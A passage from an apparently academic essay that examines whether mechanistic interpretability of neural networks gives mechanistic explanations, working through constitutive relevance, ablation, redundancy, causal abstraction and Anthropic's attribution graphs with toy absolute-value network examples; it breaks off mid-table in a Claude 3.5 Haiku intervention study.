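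The neurons might have been detecting a few familiar curved objects rather than curves in general, so the researchers tested them on artificial images. Neither the colour of a curve nor whether it was filled in made a difference. The researchers then set the weights of another network by hand, following their description of the circuit, and this network responded to the same images much as the original did.

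This is good evidence about a disposition, because the description came largely from the weights, which are the same for every input. But the disposition belongs to a group of neurons partway through the network, whereas InceptionV1 as a whole is disposed to classify pictures. The network has between 5 and 6 million parameters, and the curve circuit accounts for about 1% of them. Kästner and Crook call the work a proof of principle. They answer the worry that larger networks are hopelessly complex by saying that patterns recur inside those networks and that nobody needs to explain every parameter. They may be right, but an account of 1% of the parameters won't let anyone anticipate how InceptionV1 will classify a new photograph.

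### Entities and activities in a network

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) uses the same three strategies and does more to match networks to the New Mechanists' definitions. Its entities include neurons, connections, filters, circuits and features. Its activities include convolution, in which a small filter slides across an image and computes a value at each position, and pooling, which merges the values of a cluster of neurons into one. The process starts with the network's weights and an input image, and it finishes with a probability for each possible label. Under stable conditions the same input leads to the same steps every time, so the process meets even the regularity requirement in Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000).

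All of this happens during a run, so it belongs to a processing episode. But Rabiza also counts backpropagation and error minimisation among the activities, and these are steps in training. Backpropagation calculates how changing each weight would change the network's error, and the training algorithm uses this to adjust the weights. Backpropagation therefore helps explain how the network came to have its weights, which is part of an etiological explanation, not a constitutive one.

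Rabiza's examples are the curve circuit and a 2023 study of a small language model by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the model's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A blinded human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Activating particular features also changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

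A study like this identifies entities but shows little of their organisation. A list of 4,000 features, however well labelled, doesn't show which depend on which. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn researchers not to treat an object as a mechanism just because an interpretability method revealed it. Researchers should also find out whether changing the object affects the behaviour, what operation it performs, and how that operation depends on those of other parts. The curve circuit meets much of this standard, but the features meet very little of it.

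### What "model-level" demands

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, falsifiable, ontic and causal-mechanistic. A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong. An ontic explanation cites only real things, so "the aether pushed it" can't be an ontic explanation of why a pen fell off a desk. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, it would explain why a heated metal rod got longer by describing how its atoms vibrated harder and moved further apart, rather than by stating that all metals expand when heated.

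Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "model-level" if it is about the language model alone and not the system that people build around it. That system picks a token using the model's probabilities and may also use other software or combine several models. A model-level explanation could explain the probabilities after "A report about the Impressionists" in one run, or the model's tendency to match verbs to subjects. So an explanation can be model-level without explaining a disposition.

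The requirement restricts which dispositions the field can explain. It can explain a model's disposition to favour "has", but the disposition to print "has" belongs to the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a limitation, because only systems act in the world, and a group of interacting models may do things that nobody could understand by studying each model separately.

Their account involves generality because it aims to explain how a network generalises, or uses regularities in its training data to handle data it hasn't seen. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* when it matches what happens inside the network as well as its output. More exactly, let M be a network, D a distribution of inputs, and E an explanation in the form of an algorithm. For each layer i, E gives activations sᵢ, and M has actual activations xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent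 that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ on the inputs in D. For example, an algorithm that squares a number and takes the positive square root always has the same output as the absolute-value network, but its intermediate values don't match. On the input 3, the algorithm computes 9, while the network's hidden units take the values 3 and 0.

Whether a faithful explanation covers a disposition depends on D, the set of inputs over which it is faithful. If D contains only the input 3, the explanation covers one episode. If D contains the positive numbers, the algorithm "copy x into h1, set h2 to zero and add them" is faithful, but it would wrongly return −5 when given −5. If D contains all numbers, the explanation has to describe both units correctly, and it covers numbers that nobody will feed in. For a language model, D might be English sentences with singular subjects. An explanation faithful over all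 of them would account for a disposition, though researchers could only check it on a sample.

One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own examples raises a problem for this reading. They say that "the cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" is ontic but not causal-mechanistic, since it gives no steps from cause to effect. But explanations of standing properties, such as the fragility of a glass, often have this form. A strict demand for a step-by-step chain would therefore rule out explaining a disposition by its basis. They could answer that an algorithm gives the steps a network *would* take on any input in D. This is probably what they have in mind, but such an explanation cites what the parts are disposed to do, and Kaiser and Krickel would deny that it describes a mechanism.

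### More than one way to divide a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network's behaviour has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise a similar assumption, that every network has "One True Decomposition". They see this assumption in researchers' talk of "true" features and of carving networks at their joints.

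Sparse autoencoders can yield fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones, depending on the experimenter's choices. Researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features, but Williams and colleagues think there may be no uniquely real set to find. Biologists study mechanisms at many levels, including ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only level at which mechanisms exist. A neuron's firing, for example, may be a simple step in one mechanism and also have its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Similarly, the most useful way to decompose a network may depend on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

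Even the absolute-value network can be divided into parts in two ways. The parts can be the units h1 and h2, or two directions that combine them: the sum h1 + h2, which equals |x|, and the difference h1 − h2, which equals x. Either pair determines the other. Someone who only wants to control the output needs the sum and can ignore the difference. At x = 3, for example, setting the difference to zero while keeping the sum the same makes both units 1.5 and leaves the output at 3. But someone who wants to know how the network computes the absolute value needs h1 and h2, because the network applies ReLU to each of them separately.

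The choice of parts depends only partly on the investigator's purposes. Whatever the investigator wants to know, this network's output does not depend on the difference between h1 and h2. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis that experiments can count against. They cite a 2026 study in which individual features varied between independently trained sparse autoencoders, but the larger groups of directions they occupied were reproducible. They also cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. If this is common, it may be better to explain a lasting disposition by the algorithm than by a particular set of attention heads.

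### Is a network only a sketch of a mechanism?

Interpretability researchers describe a neural network in terms of numbers, rather than the cells and molecules of the New Mechanists' usual examples. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis of a capacity, such as Cummins gives, is a sketch of a mechanism that omits some of its structure, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once the missing structure is filled in. A description of a network's circuit that omits the hardware would seem to be a sketch too.

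It is hard to match a network's units to physical parts. Computers usually simulate networks by operating on large tables of numbers, so no piece of the chip need correspond to a unit such as h1. The exceptions are networks that run on unusual hardware with a physical node for each unit.

Rabiza accepts that descriptions of networks are sketches but argues that they are good enough. An algorithm already limits which physical systems could run it, since the system has to be able to take on the right range of states and distinguish between them. Evaluating or improving a network rarely requires more physical detail than that, except when the hardware affects how well the network works, as when a large language model runs on a phone.

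Rabiza also argues that something can be a functional mechanism, defined by what it is for, even if it exists only in mathematics. He borrows the point from Gualtiero Piccinini, who made it about Turing machines. A Turing machine's tape stores letters, its processing device reads and writes them, and these organised activities explain what the machine computes, whether or not anyone has built it. Rabiza grants that such explanations are "elliptical", meaning they leave something out.

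These replies work better for dispositions than for single runs. When the question is why one network has a disposition that another lacks, the hardware they share doesn't explain the difference. But a run is something a particular machine does at a particular time, so a full account of it would include what the machine did. An unbuilt Turing machine does nothing, so Rabiza can call it a mechanism only in the sense in which a system can be a mechanism while idle.

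Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out structure isn't enough to make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation from mechanistic explanation. But functional analysis also involves the structure of a task. Rumana argues that if what makes up a task doesn't depend on mechanisms, then functional analysis is a separate kind. Verb agreement looks like a possible case, since English grammar makes a verb's form depend on its subject's number, whatever happens inside the network that produces the sentence.

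An account of a circuit can be incomplete because it leaves out the hardware, but failing to explain how a component works is probably a worse omission. If an account says that a block "raises the score of singular verbs" without explaining how, a complete description of the chip would not make that step clearer.

### Can researchers take a network apart?

Joachim Stein (2026), in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, answers no. Several authors have argued that structurally complex systems can't be divided into parts the way mechanistic explanation requires, and neural networks appear to be structurally complex. So either networks are less complex than they look or interpretability doesn't provide mechanistic explanations. Stein claims to have empirical evidence against the first possibility and case studies that support the second.

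This argument exists only as an abstract, which Stein wrote for a conference in Salzburg in September 2026. The abstract doesn't specify the evidence or the cases. *Complexity Reduction, Explainability, and Interpretability (KEI)*, from the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, lists the talk but no paper of that title.

The closest thing to a full paper on this is Stein and Raidl (2026), *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, which is about training. The adjustment to each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so the weights influence one another's changes. Training can also be sensitive to the initial weights. In one study that Stein and Raidl describe, researchers drew the initial weights from differently scaled versions of the same distribution, and the networks' error rates on test data differed by as much as 12%. But a complex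 training process can still produce a simple network. Even if this kind of feedback produced the absolute-value network, h1 and h2 would still have separate jobs.

A trained network could be hard to decompose if what each part does depends heavily on what many others are doing. Hu and colleagues cite some evidence of such dependence. When researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. Rabiza concedes that large networks may have such interdependent parts, and that decomposition may then explain only small subsystems or toy models. Where decomposition fails, he suggests explaining a network's behaviour by the overall pattern of its connections.

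Parts that depend on each other can still be separable. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that helps plan movements. While a mouse waits to move, activity in both the left and right halves of this region predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Although the halves interact a great deal, the researchers could disturb them separately and together, and the results suggested that either half can maintain the plan and restore the other.

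The curve circuit is a hard case for Stein, because Cammarata and colleagues analysed its parts and then built a working copy by hand. The language-model features fit Stein's view better, since labelling features does not show how they interact. So Stein may be right about some of the field's central results and wrong about others.

If Stein is right, explanations of a network's dispositions are harder to defend than explanations of a single run. In a single run, every other part of the network has a definite value, so a researcher can measure the effect of ablating one attention head. But if the rest of the network compensates by different amounts on different inputs, the measurement may not hold for another input. The head may then have no constant role that could help explain the network's dispositions.

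### What each author sets out to explain

Hu and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they are explaining precisely enough to tell what kind of organisation an explanation has to capture. Many of the philosophical works don't specify whether the thing to be explained is an episode or a disposition.

| Work | What it sets out to explain | Episode or disposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Kästner and Crook | Patterns of behaviour, including responses to new inputs | Disposition |
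| Rabiza | How networks make decisions | Unclear |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Behaviour over a chosen distribution of inputs | Disposition, unless the distribution is a single input |
| Williams and colleagues | "Events, behaviours or conditions" | Unclear |
| Piccinini and Craver | Cognitive capacities | Disposition |
| Rumana | The behaviour of organisms | Unclear |
| Stein | The behaviour of neural networks | Unclear |
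| Stein and Raidl | How weights change during training | Neither |
| Hu and colleagues | Whatever behaviour a researcher specifies | Unclear |

Rabiza's position is unclear. He describes a mechanism that starts with an image and ends with a set of probabilities, and he wants to show how computations lead to individual decisions, which suggests episodes. But he also wants explanations that generalise across inputs, and he admits that his strategy usually misses what the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls "run transparency", knowledge of how a program ran on particular hardware with particular data. Williams and colleagues' list allows both readings, since an event can be a single run and a condition can last as long as the weights do.

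## How can one tell that a part helps to make up what the network does?

Most of a network's parts have nothing to do with any one thing it does, whether a single run or a disposition. New Mechanists call the parts that belong in an explanation constitutively relevant. The best-known test for this comes from Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, and interpretability researchers already use a similar one. Other philosophers have since found a flaw in the logic of Craver's test and disagree about how to fix it.

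### Changing the part and changing the whole

In Craver's notation, a system S does its ψ-ing by means of parts, the Xs, that do their φ-ings. Craver and colleagues restate the test as three conditions, which are together sufficient for X's φ-ing to be constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing:

1. X is a part of S.
2. In the conditions that the request for explanation is about, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
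3. In those conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Craver called this mutual manipulability. He added that a part is irrelevant if neither kind of change is possible.

The second condition calls for a bottom-up experiment, such as silencing some neurons and watching what the animal does. The third calls for a top-down experiment, such as giving the animal a task and recording from the neurons. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, recall one of Craver's reasons for wanting both. Blood flow in the brain rises when someone does a mental task, but preventing the rise would not stop them from doing it, so the rise is not part of the mechanism. Conversely, as Krickel notes in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, people can't complete half-finished words unless their hearts are beating, but nobody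 can alter the heartbeat by altering how someone completes words. Craver therefore treats the heartbeat as a background condition.

In interpretability, the bottom-up experiments are ablation and activation patching, and the top-down experiment is to change the input and read the activations. A property that researchers can read off the activations but that the network doesn't use is like the blood flow, while a unit with the same activation on every input is like the heart. Suppose we add a unit c to the absolute-value network that always contributes 10 to the output, and then subtract 10 to cancel it. Setting c to zero changes the output at x = 3 from 3 to −7, even though c does nothing to distinguish one input from another. Replacing c with its average over many inputs changes nothing, because the average is also 10.

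The result of a bottom-up experiment can depend on what the experimenter puts in the part's place. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, reports that researchers generally consider setting an activation to zero unprincipled unless zero is the unit's default. Replacing activations with their average can also mislead. If the activations of two neurons always lie somewhere on a circle, their average is the centre, where no input would put them.

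The match is looser for the top-down condition. Craver requires a change to what the whole system is doing, whereas a researcher who replaces "A report" with "Some reports" starts a different run, with a different cause, and compares the two runs.

### Why nobody can change a whole by itself

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that top-down experiments cannot be ideal interventions, as Craver took them to be. Craver borrowed the idea of an ideal intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. In Woodward's account, an ideal intervention to test whether one thing affects another has to be surgical, which means that it may affect the second thing only through the first. To find out whether barometers cause storms, we should move the needle by hand and not by lowering the air pressure, which might itself bring on a storm.

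Baumgartner and Gebharter's example of a whole is the movement of a Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. The movement can't change unless something in those cells changes too. But the movement consists in what the cells do, so it doesn't cause what they do. The touch must therefore affect the cells by a route that doesn't go through the movement. This makes the touch a common cause of both, so it isn't a surgical intervention on the movement. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed".

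Likewise, changing a run of the absolute-value network means changing its input, its output or at least one activation. Nobody can change the run separately and have the activations change as a result.

If top-down interventions have to be surgical, nothing meets Craver's third condition. Woodward later relaxed his definition to allow for wholes and their parts, but Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that this makes constitution a kind of causation. Bert Leuridan accepts that result, while most New Mechanists do not. The objection doesn't apply to bottom-up experiments. Kistler (2025) points out in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* that nobody denies that top-down experiments exist or that they help scientists find the parts of mechanisms. The disagreement is over how to interpret those experiments.

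### Repairing the test

Krickel's repair is to divide the phenomenon into stages. Her example is a mouse finding its way through a pool to a hidden platform. The mouse's entering the water can cause later activity in its hippocampus, which can then cause the mouse to reach the platform. These events don't overlap, so ordinary causation can link them. On her definition, a part's activity is constitutively relevant if it takes place within the phenomenon, some stage of the phenomenon causes it, and it causes some stage.

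Krickel defines relevance for single, concrete episodes. Scientists can generalise by comparing many similar episodes, and they may find that what mattered in one does not matter in most. She imagines a mouse with a weak stomach that growls whenever the mouse moves fast, and the growling affects how it moves. The growling is relevant to that mouse's movements but not to those of mice in general.

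Craver, Glennan and Povich, who wrote the 2021 restatement, drop the intervention on the whole. Building on Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, they hold that a part is constitutively relevant if it lies causally between the phenomenon's input and its output. Their test combines three experiments with a matching requirement, and h2 passes it for the input −3:

- Feed in −3 but hold h2 at zero. The output changes from 3 to 0.
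- Feed in 0 but set h2 to 3. The output is 3, as it would be for −3.
- Feed in −3 and leave the network alone. The output is 3, and so is h2.
- The value of h2 that the experimenter produced matches the value that the input produced.

Baumgartner and Casini object that this makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, which Craver had set out to avoid. They also object that the test can show that a part is relevant but never that it is irrelevant, and that a part can pass it without carrying anything from input to output. In their example of such a part, a background condition differs between the experiments. Similarly, an attention head in a language model might respond to the subject's number only in short sentences and affect the verb only in long ones. It could pass every experiment if the researcher used the right sentence for each, yet never carry the subject's number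 to the verb. The remedy is to keep the background fixed, block the other routes, and check whether a change in the input still reaches the output.

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory turns the original objection into a definition: constitution consists in the impossibility of changing a phenomenon without also changing some of its parts. A part is constitutively relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of the phenomenon's parts such that everything that causes a change in the phenomenon also causes a change in at least one member of the set. The set is minimal if it would lose this property without any one of its members. Krickel had complained that earlier theories of this kind need a claim about *every* intervention, which no experiment can establish. Baumgartner and Casini accept that scientists can support such a claim only inductively, by trying and failing to find an exception.

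For a single run of a feed-forward network, one whose calculations never loop back, causal betweenness seems to fit best. The input and output are well defined, and the researcher knows every connection between them. Keeping the background fixed and blocking the other routes is usually hard, but it is easy in a network. Changing the input from −3 to −5 while holding h1 at zero changes the output from 3 to 5, so h2 carries the difference. Changing the input from 3 to 5 while holding h1 at 3 leaves the output at 3, so h2 carries none of the effect in that case. The drawback is that explaining a run by its circuit becomes a kind of causal explanation, though interpretability researchers may not mind.

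Kistler raises a different problem for betweenness. If a mechanism is just whatever lies between its input and output, then each of its parts is also just whatever lies between that part's input and output, and the same goes for the parts of those parts. Only a single chain of the smallest steps remains, and the larger parts are just names for stretches of it. In a network, the smallest steps are multiplications and additions, and "circuit" would be a label for some of them. Kistler replies that scientists can manipulate and measure the larger parts directly, which is a reason to think they are real. He proposes testing each part with techniques suited to its size, and only then combining the results into a model with several levels.

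### One run and every run

The calculations for the absolute-value network are short enough to set out in full.

| Change to the network | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = −3 | What the network now returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | The absolute value of x |
| h1 held at zero | 0 | 3 | −x if x is negative, otherwise zero |
| h2 held at zero | 3 | 0 | x if x is positive, otherwise zero |
| Weight from h2 to the output doubled | 3 | 6 | x if x is positive, otherwise −2x |
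| Weight into h1 doubled, weight out of h1 halved | 3 | 3 | The absolute value of x |

By the bottom-up test, then, h2 is irrelevant to the run at x = 3 but relevant to the disposition to return absolute values.

Someone could object that h2 matters at x = 3, because setting it to 5 would change the output to 8. Craver's second condition requires only that *some* change to the part would change the whole. Krickel's definition might also include h2, since feeding in −5 instead of 3 would have changed h2, and changing h2 would have changed the output. One reply is that staying at zero is not an activity. Another is that h2 fails the matching requirement, since it is never 5 when the input is 3. Baumgartner and Casini see no purpose for that requirement if being causally between just means lying on a path from input to output. In this example, it serves to exclude h2, which lies on such a path.

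These philosophers do not discuss trained networks, but the example suggests a distinction that none of them draws. Changing an activation in one run tests whether a part is relevant to that episode. To test whether it is relevant to a disposition, a researcher has to change the weights, or remove the part for all inputs, and see how the network's responses as a whole change. In the last row of the table, changing the weights on either side of h1 raises its activation at x = 3 from 3 to 6, so the steps of the run are different, but the disposition is the same.

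Strictly, whether an intervention tests a part's relevance to an episode or to a disposition depends on the range of inputs over which the researcher measures the effect. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at some value, from a soft one, which replaces the rule that computes it. Holding h2 at zero is a hard intervention, and changing the weight from x to h2 is a soft one. Either kind can test relevance to an episode if the researcher measures the effect on one input, or to a disposition if the researcher measures it on all inputs or, with a language model, on a sample.

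The weights fail the betweenness test for any run, because the input doesn't affect them. Craver and his co-authors face the same difficulty with a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle of the pedals in place. They want to count the bracket as part of the mechanism that turns pedalling into movement. Baumgartner and Casini reply that pedalling doesn't change the bracket, so it can't be causally between the pedalling and the movement. If Baumgartner and Casini are right, the weights are standing conditions of a run and not parts of its mechanism.

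Baumgartner and Casini's theory gives the weights a larger role when the phenomenon is the disposition. With the wiring fixed, the outputs that the absolute-value network would give can change only if at least one of its four weights changes. Each weight is needed in this set because changing it alone is enough to change some of the outputs. So all four are constitutively relevant, and simple algebra proves this without an inductive search. This assumes that a disposition can have parts, and Kaiser and Krickel would deny that it has parts in time.

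### Changing a disposition from above

To test top-down whether a part is relevant to a disposition, one would have to change the disposition itself. Baumgartner and Casini make a similar point about the worm that backs up when something touches its head. Tapping the worm supplies an input, but changing how it responds to taps would require something like rewiring its brain. For a network, the obvious counterpart is to train the disposition away and see which parts change.

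Suppose we train the absolute-value network to return 0 for −3. Each training step changes every weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. If the error is half the squared difference between output and target, and the step size is 0.01, the first step changes the weight into h2 from −1 to −0.91 and the weight out of it from 1 to 0.91, which lowers the output from 3 to about 2.48. The weights of h1 don't change, because h1 is zero at this input and a small change to its weights would not affect the output. In this case, training changes only the parts that produced the old response.

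That result is fragile. If we add a spare unit h3 that also computes ReLU(−x) but has a weight of zero to the output, removing it would change nothing, so it plays no part in the disposition. Yet the first training step moves its outgoing weight from 0 to −0.09, a change as large as the one to h2's outgoing weight, because a negative contribution from h3 would reduce the error just as well. If training continues, h2 will still respond to −3, but h3 will cancel some of what h2 adds to the output. Training will then have partly weakened the old disposition and partly masked it. Looking at which parts change therefore picks out both h2, which contributed to the old disposition, and h3, which didn't.

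The problem of fat hands arises again here, because training changes the disposition only by changing weights. On Baumgartner and Casini's theory this is not a defect, because they expect every cause of a change in the phenomenon to change some part as well. But a researcher can learn little about any particular part from a single training run. They would still need to remove the altered parts from the original network, one by one or in groups, to find out which ones mattered.

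### Parts that ablation misses

Removing parts one by one can miss a part that contributes if another part can do the same job. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, so removing one may change nothing, although both normally do the work. Craver and his co-authors concede that their experiments have this limitation. On Baumgartner and Casini's theory, both kidneys count as contributing parts, though perhaps as members of different minimal sets.

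Mueller distinguishes two ways this can happen in a network. In overdetermination, several causes operate together and each would have been enough on its own. The standard example is two children whose stones hit a bottle at the same moment. In a network, suppose two units each equal 1 and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

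In preemption, one cause does the work and another would have done it if the first had failed. We can add a backup unit to the original absolute-value network:

b = ReLU(−x − h2)

output = h1 + h2 + b

At x = −3, h2 is 3, so b is ReLU(3 − 3), which is 0, and the output is 3. If we hold h2 at zero, b becomes 3 and the output is still 3. The output is also 3 if we hold only b at zero, and it falls to 0 only if we hold both at zero. A researcher who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although h2 normally produces the whole output at this input.

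Backups in real networks are often only partial. If the weight from b to the output were 2/3, removing h2 would lower the output from 3 to 2. The researcher would find h2 but credit it with only a third of what it contributes. Mueller counts two published findings in language models, "backup heads" and the "Hydra effect", as cases of preemption. When he wrote in 2024, he knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model. He thinks that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component still makes a visible difference. But redundancy in general is common. Researchers can often remove many of a network's weights with little loss of performance.

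Testing every combination of parts would solve the problem, but there are far too many. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and more than 10⁴³ possible sets. Mueller suggests searching greedily, adding one part at a time to the set under test, or removing the parts already found and testing the rest again. He also recommends injecting activity into silent parts. Setting b to 3 when x is 0 gives an output of 3, which shows what b can do. But injection also picks out h2 at x = 3, so it is better at finding parts that could matter than parts that did.

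An experimenter can also stop the backup from responding. In path patching, which Geiger and colleagues describe, the experimenter changes one component and freezes others at their previous values. Removing h2 at x = −3 while holding b at its usual zero gives an output of 0, which shows h2's full contribution. This works only if the experimenter has frozen the right components.

Even after someone finds b, it isn't obvious that it should count as relevant. Unlike a kidney, which works all the time, b is zero for every x in the undamaged network, so removing it for all inputs would leave the disposition to return absolute values intact. It supports a different disposition, to return absolute values even if h2 fails. Researchers who discover a backup by ablation should therefore be careful about which of the two dispositions they say it explains.

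Researchers can also miss parts because they measure only the final output. Samuel Marks and colleagues found a circuit by which Pythia 70M, a small language model, predicts "4" after a list numbered from 1 to 3. The circuit included a feature in layer 3 for continuing sequences, but nothing that explained what activated it. Mueller reran the method to explain that feature's activation instead of the model's prediction. He found features in the earliest layer that detect particular numbers, which feed into features for lists of numbers, which in turn feed into features for *increasing* lists. These earlier features help show which other sequences the model would continue. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some of them when the aim is to understand how a model will generalise, although including all of them would make the circuit unreadable.

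### Testing a whole algorithm

All these tests can show whether a part matters, but not what it does. Geiger and colleagues point out that an ablation study can show that a network uses a concept without showing how. Their theory of causal abstraction sets a stricter standard for a proposed algorithm as a whole.

The researcher first writes the algorithm as a causal model, H, with a few variables and rules. The network is a much more detailed causal model, L. An alignment assigns a group of the network's variables to each variable of H and leaves the rest out. It supplies a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the one to interventions on the other. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that the alignment covers,

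τ(the result of running L under i) = the result of running H under ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Two different algorithms can compute the absolute value of x. One finds the sign of x and multiplies x by it. The other finds the positive part of x and the negative part (the size of x if x is negative, and otherwise zero), and adds them. Both always give the right answer, but we can tell them apart using what Geiger and colleagues call interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have had on another input.

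Suppose the sign corresponds to h1 and h2 together. We run the network on 3 but give both units their values from a run on −5. The algorithm now has an x of 3 and a negative sign, so it predicts −3, but the network returns 5. If we try every pairing of the inputs 3, −3, 5 and −5, the prediction is correct in only 4 cases out of 16, the four where the two inputs are the same and the swap changes nothing. This proportion, here 25%, is the interchange intervention accuracy. The algorithm with positive and negative parts scores 100% if its two parts correspond to h1 and h2. For example, if we put the h2 from −5 into the run on 3, the algorithm predicts 3 + 5, and the network returns 8.

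This partly answers Kistler's worry that larger parts are only names. One can easily group h1 and h2 under the name "sign", but the experiment shows that the group does not do what a sign would do in that algorithm.

The standard is only as general as the interventions it covers. If both runs always use the same input, interchange intervention accuracy measures only whether the algorithm's outputs match the network's. An algorithm that is wrong about negative numbers can still score 100% if the test uses only positive ones, as it can on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness.

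## What does tracing the processing of one input explain?

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed, but researchers may not know what algorithm to propose for how a large language model completed a particular sentence. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for developing a proposal from a single run of a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

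### How to draw an attribution graph

The method begins by replacing the neurons in the model's feedforward blocks with units that are easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks. It has up to 30 million units for Haiku, and its training penalises it for having many of them active at once. These units are the features. Each one reads the model's numbers at one layer and can write to the output of the feedforward block in that layer and in every later one. If x(ℓ) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, the features' activations a(ℓ) and the imitated output y′(ℓ) are:

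a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

y′(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

E and D are the transcoder's weights for reading and writing, and JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that returns zero for anything below a threshold. Replacing the feedforward blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens.

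That is not accurate enough to explain a particular run, so the researchers then fit the replacement to one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head attends to each position and the factors by which the model rescales its numbers, and fix both in the replacement. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, they add an error term equal to the difference. Because of these error terms, the resulting "local replacement model" has exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and departs from it further away.

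With attention and rescaling fixed, what reaches each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s in this run and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct connections between the two. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens, and its edges are these contributions. If we treat h1 and h2 in the absolute-value network as features, the graph for an input of 3 has an edge of 3 from x to h1 and another edge of 3 from h1 to the output. It leaves out h2, which is inactive. The graph for −5 has h2 but not h1.

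The weight w in that network is the same for every input, but in a transformer it depends partly on attention. Suppose that s has an activation of 2 and a fixed weight of 0.5 to t, and that an attention head would add 1 to this weight if it attended only to s. In a run where the head gives s 30% of its attention, the edge is 2 × (0.5 + 0.3), or 1.6. In a run where the head gives s none, the edge is 2 × 0.5, or 1, even though s is just as active and the model's weights are the same.

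Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths and keep those responsible for about 80% of the influence. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". Finally, they change the activity of some supernodes in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

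### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98%. It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence and produced "Austin" without identifying the state.

The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas and, to a lesser extent, features for the word "state" activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then raise the probability of "Austin", partly by activating features that promote that specific word. Another edge connects the Dallas features directly to the features that promote "Austin".

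Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before testing them. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin-promoting features but left the capital-naming ones largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the capital-naming and Austin-promoting features but had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited the capital-naming features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

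They also replaced the Texas features with features for other places. They ran a similar prompt about Oakland, found the California features, and activated them in the Dallas run while inhibiting the Texas features. They did the same with four other cities.

| City in the other prompt | Features activated in place of Texas | Strength | New answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
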